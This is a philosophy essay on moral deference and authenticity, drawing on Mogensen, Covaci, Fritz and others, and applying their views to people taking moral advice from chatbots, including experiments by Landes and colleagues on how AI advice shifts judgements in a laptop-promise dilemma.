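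Covaci argues that authentic interaction sometimes has no value even where Mogensen's conditions hold. Her example is Robert, who grew up in a sexist environment and is trying to change, but still struggles to recognise sexism. A colleague who hopes to become his friend tells him that some people in her home country think women who dress immodestly lose their right not to be harassed. She asks what he thinks, but he has to get back to his desk. Later his friend Lisa tells him that harassment is wrong however a woman dresses. He doesn't see why, but he believes her, and the next day he tells his colleague that this is his view.

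The relationship is fairly personal and the stakes are low, so Skarsaune's account seems to imply that Robert should have given his own opinion. Covaci finds this hard to believe, since deferring is how someone like Robert starts to improve. Mogensen and Skarsaune could reply that authenticity is only a pro tanto reason and that Robert had better reasons to defer. Covaci doesn't think this reply is enough, because she can't see anything even slightly good about Robert revealing his sexism. She also considers a version of Robert who isn't trying to change and only says what his colleague wants to hear. She thinks this would be bad because he lied to his colleague, not because he was inauthentic.

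Robert clearly did well to listen to Lisa, but Covaci is too quick to say that his colleague loses nothing. The colleague is deciding whether to become friends with him, so she would want to know how he thinks about harassment, and Covaci herself grants that finding out could be good for her. In Covaci's story, the colleague misses out on this mostly because Robert doesn't mention Lisa. He could have deferred to Lisa and still told his colleague that he hadn't been sure and that Lisa had corrected him.

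### Changing one's mind without deferring

Other people's opinions can also affect what someone believes even if she doesn't adopt them. In *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, Mogensen argues that people should suspend judgement when they know they are in what he calls a brute conflict in intuition. In such a conflict, neither side is ignorant of the facts or reasoning badly, but they still see the matter differently.

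Suppose Eleanor and her friend are discussing a farmer who gives his animals good lives and kills them painlessly. Eating the meat seems obviously fine to Eleanor and obviously wrong to her friend. They agree on the facts, and neither has a further argument. Eleanor normally trusts her moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable. Mogensen argues that she must trust her friend's intuitions just as much, since an intuition isn't better evidence simply because it is hers. She then has equally good reasons to think that eating the meat is fine and that it is wrong, so she should believe neither.

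Eleanor could keep her view if she had another reason for it, or good grounds for thinking her friend more likely to be mistaken. Mogensen also isn't inclined to extend the requirement to disagreements about what is funny or disgusting.

Mogensen rejects the simpler argument that Eleanor should take her friend seriously because the friend is usually right about ethics, since Eleanor would be judging her friend's record by her own opinions and could count each new disagreement against the friend. Even a perfect record might not help. He imagines two people who agree on every moral question except whether consensual incest is wrong. Their agreement about everything else gives neither much reason to expect the other to be right about that.

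This is consistent with his explanation of why deference bothers us, because suspending judgement isn't deferring. Fritz distinguishes three ways Eleanor could respond to her friend. She could become less confident that eating the meat is fine, suspend judgement, or switch to believing that it is wrong because her friend thinks so. Only switching is moral deference, so someone could object to it and still think that she ought to suspend judgement.

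Hills disagrees, arguing that if we should base our moral beliefs on the reasons that make them true, the mere fact that someone disagrees shouldn't change them, since it can't explain why anything is right or wrong. Fritz replies by comparing two careful thinkers, Ephraim and Wanda, who reason in the same way, except that Wanda becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have thought longer about a question disagree with her. She keeps her belief and can still explain it, apply it to new cases and act on it for the right reasons, so her humility doesn't reduce her moral understanding. Suspending judgement does mean giving up the belief, but so does suspending it to think more, and Hills has no reason to forbid that.

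Fritz makes a similar reply to Howell's worry about disconnected beliefs. Becoming less confident only weakens beliefs a person already has, so it is more likely to remove a conflict among them than to create one.

If authenticity were a strong reason not to defer, it would probably also be a reason not to suspend judgement, and Mogensen's two arguments would conflict. If a lifelong campaigner for animals gave up her convictions after meeting one person with the opposite intuition, many people would say that she wasn't being true to herself, even though she hadn't adopted anyone else's view. Since Mogensen doubts that authenticity has this kind of value, he can consistently tell the campaigner to suspend judgement.

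His view about intuitions even seems to allow some deference. Suppose Eleanor has no intuition about the painless farm but learns that her friend finds it clearly wrong. By Mogensen's principle, her friend's intuition gives her as much initial justification for believing this as one of her own would. She could then rely on that intuition to conclude that eating the meat is wrong, and her belief would be no worse supported than most people's beliefs about runaway trolleys.

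## What follows for taking moral advice from AI?

Howell's moral-advice app was imaginary in 2012, but anyone can now ask a chatbot a moral question and get a verdict. Mogensen published his explanation years before ChatGPT, so applying it to chatbots goes beyond what he wrote.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses a dilemma in which someone has promised to sell an old laptop to her uncle for $200, then finds that she could get $300 for it online. Suppose she asks a chatbot, it tells her to take the $300, and she does so without wondering why. On Mogensen's account, this should bother us for the same reason as Eleanor giving up meat on her friend's word. Her action expresses a view about promises that isn't hers, and it matters little whether the view came from a friend or a machine. If authenticity is valuable, she has a pro tanto reason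 to work out the answer herself.

An AI system that knew Eleanor's values and only worked out what they implied would be less troubling, just as an adviser who shares her values is. But it would have to rely on what she says she values, which may not be what she really cares about.

If authenticity has no value, perhaps because there is no true self to betray, then the unease is no objection to asking a machine. To decide whether asking is wise, the seller would still need to know whether the machine's moral advice is any good, whether someone is using it to manipulate her, and whether relying on it will make her worse at judging such things herself. If its advice were better than her own judgement, Enoch's argument about the risk to other people would be a reason to follow it.

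An interviewer from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked Mogensen whether people should leave questions about the moral status of AI to a future superintelligence. He replied that this would obviously make sense if we were certain that a system far better than us at moral reasoning would arrive before any AI that mattered morally. This is only weak evidence of what he thinks about deferring to AI, because he didn't mention authenticity, and such a system could explain its arguments so that people wouldn't have to defer to it. He also doubted that the system's advice would end an entrenched practice, since factory farming has survived decades of criticism from philosophers like Peter Singer.

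It is hard to know how reliable today's systems are on moral questions. Landes and colleagues mention that Dillion and colleagues found people rated an AI model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. But people can like advice that is wrong. For their own experiments, Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argue both sides of the laptop dilemma, and it produced a fluent case for each. So whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can choose its verdict. A friend may be biased too, but a chatbot can advise millions of people at once.

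### Can a machine give testimony?

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) would deny that the laptop seller has received testimony. It argues that asserting something means taking responsibility for it. Others can ask the speaker to defend the claim, and can blame her if she made it carelessly. Since nobody can hold a machine responsible like this, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything. On this view, a machine's output gives no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it.

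They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't told her anything, and she alone is responsible for her belief.

So a machine's output can still support a belief if someone has observed that it is reliable. Doctors can check an AI system's diagnoses against what later happens to the patients. Moral verdicts are much harder to check this way, whether they come from a machine or a friend, but a friend can at least answer for what she said. If the uncle is hurt, the seller can go back to her friend and ask what she was thinking. She could get a chatbot to apologize too, but on Sparrow and Flenady's view nobody would be accepting blame.

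The argument depends on the premise that machines can't be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady say that nearly everyone who writes about AI ethics accepts this. They accept it because they think we can't make sense of remorse or punishment in something without an expressive face and body, a view they admit is controversial.

Even if they are right, the authenticity explanation still applies. Someone who makes a moral decision by reading tea leaves isn't accepting testimony, but her decision still doesn't express her values. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony affects who is responsible for it and when to believe it, but either way the answer isn't the seller's own.

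### Asking all the time

A chatbot is available at any hour, unlike a friend, which makes it easier to defer repeatedly. This matters if Covaci is right that the real fault lies in repeated deference. She argues that working out what to do takes practice. It involves noticing which considerations are relevant, weighing them, and imagining how each option would turn out. Deferring replaces some or all of this thinking. Doing so once does no harm, but someone who defers all the time stops improving and may get worse. Covaci concludes that repeated deference is pro tanto bad, even for someone who each time had good reason to defer.

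She supports this with research on how people become experts in fields such as chess and music, which suggests that practice is necessary but not sufficient. Skills built through years of disciplined practice seem to hold up well when experts stop using them, while abilities acquired more casually, such as solving crosswords, tend to decline. Most people's moral judgement is presumably more like their crossword ability. But none of this research tested moral thinking, so the claim that constant deference weakens it is plausible rather than established.

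Covaci also thinks working things out has value beyond the answers it produces. She imagines a pill that would put the same answers in our heads without the effort, and suspects many people would refuse it. People settle what friendship or honesty means to them by deliberating, and so shape who they are.

This sounds much like the ideal that Mogensen doubts. But it doesn't require a true self that people must stay faithful to, since on Covaci's view they make their values more definite as they go along. Her point about practice doesn't depend on any view of the self, so losing the ability to judge for oneself would be a reason to limit AI advice even if authenticity were worthless.

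How strong this reason is depends on how people use the advice. Someone who asks once about the laptop loses very little, but someone who asks about every promise may not know what to say when a friend wants an answer and her phone is dead.

### Do people defer to chatbots?

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK to find out whether AI advice changes people's moral judgements, and why. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop. Each came with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". All participants then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done.

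People who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who received generous advice. This gap didn't differ significantly depending on whether the advice was credited to the AI or the philosopher, though people rated the philosopher as more reliable. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a difference of several points, perhaps as many as ten.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, did find a bias against AI. Their participants were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed an AI had produced it, whether or not one had. But participants had to guess the source, and some may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked what they read. Landes and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, so their result is better evidence about the effect of a label.

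In their second experiment, 490 people first answered either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then tried a program called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to give either useful or useless advice. For example, the useless advice for one participant with lazy teammates was daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Afterwards everyone saw advice from the first experiment, presented as AdviceAI's, and answered the dilemma again.

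Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and by about the same amount whether the program had been useful or useless. That figure includes movement in either direction, so it overstates how far people followed the advice. The paper's regression implies a net shift of about 18 points towards the selfish option after selfish advice, but only 6 to 11 points towards the generous option after generous advice.

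The third experiment tested whether the reasons in the advice were what persuaded people. This time all 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then got a selfish recommendation. One group got the same plausible reasons as before, a second got a neutral restatement of the dilemma with no reasons, and a third got absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

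The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding plausible reasons moved them about 10 points, which wasn't significantly more. Adding absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, but the researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise treating it with caution. They conclude that people defer to AI moral advice as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. They also report that Krügel and colleagues found much the same with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, where adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice made no difference.

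### Is it really deference?

The experiments show that the advice influenced people, but they don't clearly show that people deferred to it. That's partly because the comparison between advice with plausible reasons and advice with no reasons wasn't very precise. The results are compatible with reasons adding nothing or doubling the advice's effect.

The reason for selling the laptop online is also obvious, since it brings in another $100. The version without reasons even repeated both prices. Participants who read "sell the laptop for more money" could easily have supplied the argument themselves and given it more weight than before, in which case they would have been weighing a reason rather than taking the program's word. A better test would use a dilemma in which few people would think of the best reason unaided.

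Nobody answered the dilemma twice without seeing a recommendation, so some of the shift may come from answering a second time. Initial answers were well on the generous side, and people who answered less carefully the second time would tend to move towards the middle. This can't explain why the group given absurd reasons moved the other way, but it could account for part of the 7-point shift after the bare recommendation.

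The shifts were also small compared with what Eleanor does. After reading selfish advice with plausible reasons or no reasons, people still favoured keeping the promise on average, just less strongly. Fritz would call this becoming less confident, which he distinguishes from deferring. Landes and colleagues use a broader definition, on which people defer whenever they give someone's word considerable weight. That definition is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from their results about how many people would let a chatbot make a moral decision for them.

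Participants mostly said that the recommendation hadn't affected their answers. If they were wrong, the unease that Mogensen describes offers little protection. Eleanor and the people judging her know that she got her view from a friend. But someone who drifts towards a chatbot's view without noticing will think the view is her own, so she will see no reason to feel uneasy.

AI systems have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Landes and colleagues note that advice may be more persuasive in longer conversations than in the short passages they used, and newer models can probably offer better reasons. If so, the reasons themselves may persuade people more often, which would be an improvement. But if people reject advice only when it looks absurd, they will reject less of it as obvious mistakes become rarer, even if subtler mistakes remain.

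### Advisers that show instead of telling

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) propose that artificial moral advisors should inspire people to think, and should not act as authorities. In their example of the difference, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. He could tell Sonja, who would take his word for it, or he could point at the window and let her see for herself. Either way she learns that it is raining, but if she looks, her belief does not depend on him.

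They favour a Socratic advisor, which asks questions and leaves the user to reach a conclusion. They hope this will keep people's moral skills in use and improve their motives, which they consider essential to making someone a better moral agent. Someone who only follows instructions may act well while she has the advisor and go back to her old ways without it.

The proposal also avoids much of the problem Sparrow and Flenady raise. In another example, Rahij and Sonja have a running joke about having messed up the statistics in each other's papers. When Rahij repeats it, Sonja realises she really has made a mistake. He doesn't mean it seriously, but she learns something because she can check it. A chatbot's output can likewise point someone to a good reason even if nobody vouches for it.

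The selfish advice about the laptop included the claim that the uncle "will likely understand". A seller who adopts the verdict without weighing the reasons never considers whether this is true. If she weighs them, she can use what she knows about her uncle and the chatbot doesn't. She might decide that he would be hurt, or ring him and ask whether he minds. She may still end up with the $300, but she will know why that was all right, and why it wouldn't have been if he had already got rid of his old computer.

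Adding reasons to a verdict may not be enough to get people to think like this. If Landes and colleagues interpret their experiments correctly, many users will take the recommendation and pay little attention to the argument. An advisor meant to inspire would probably have to withhold its verdict, at least at first.

Asking questions instead of giving recommendations has drawbacks. Some people need an answer quickly, and others will reason badly however good the questions are, and someone else may suffer as a result. Questions can also steer people. An advisor that only asked what the seller could do with another $100 would push her towards one answer as surely as a recommendation would. It may be best for an advisor to stick to balanced questions when someone is selling a laptop, but to say plainly that something is wrong when a user is about to do serious harm.
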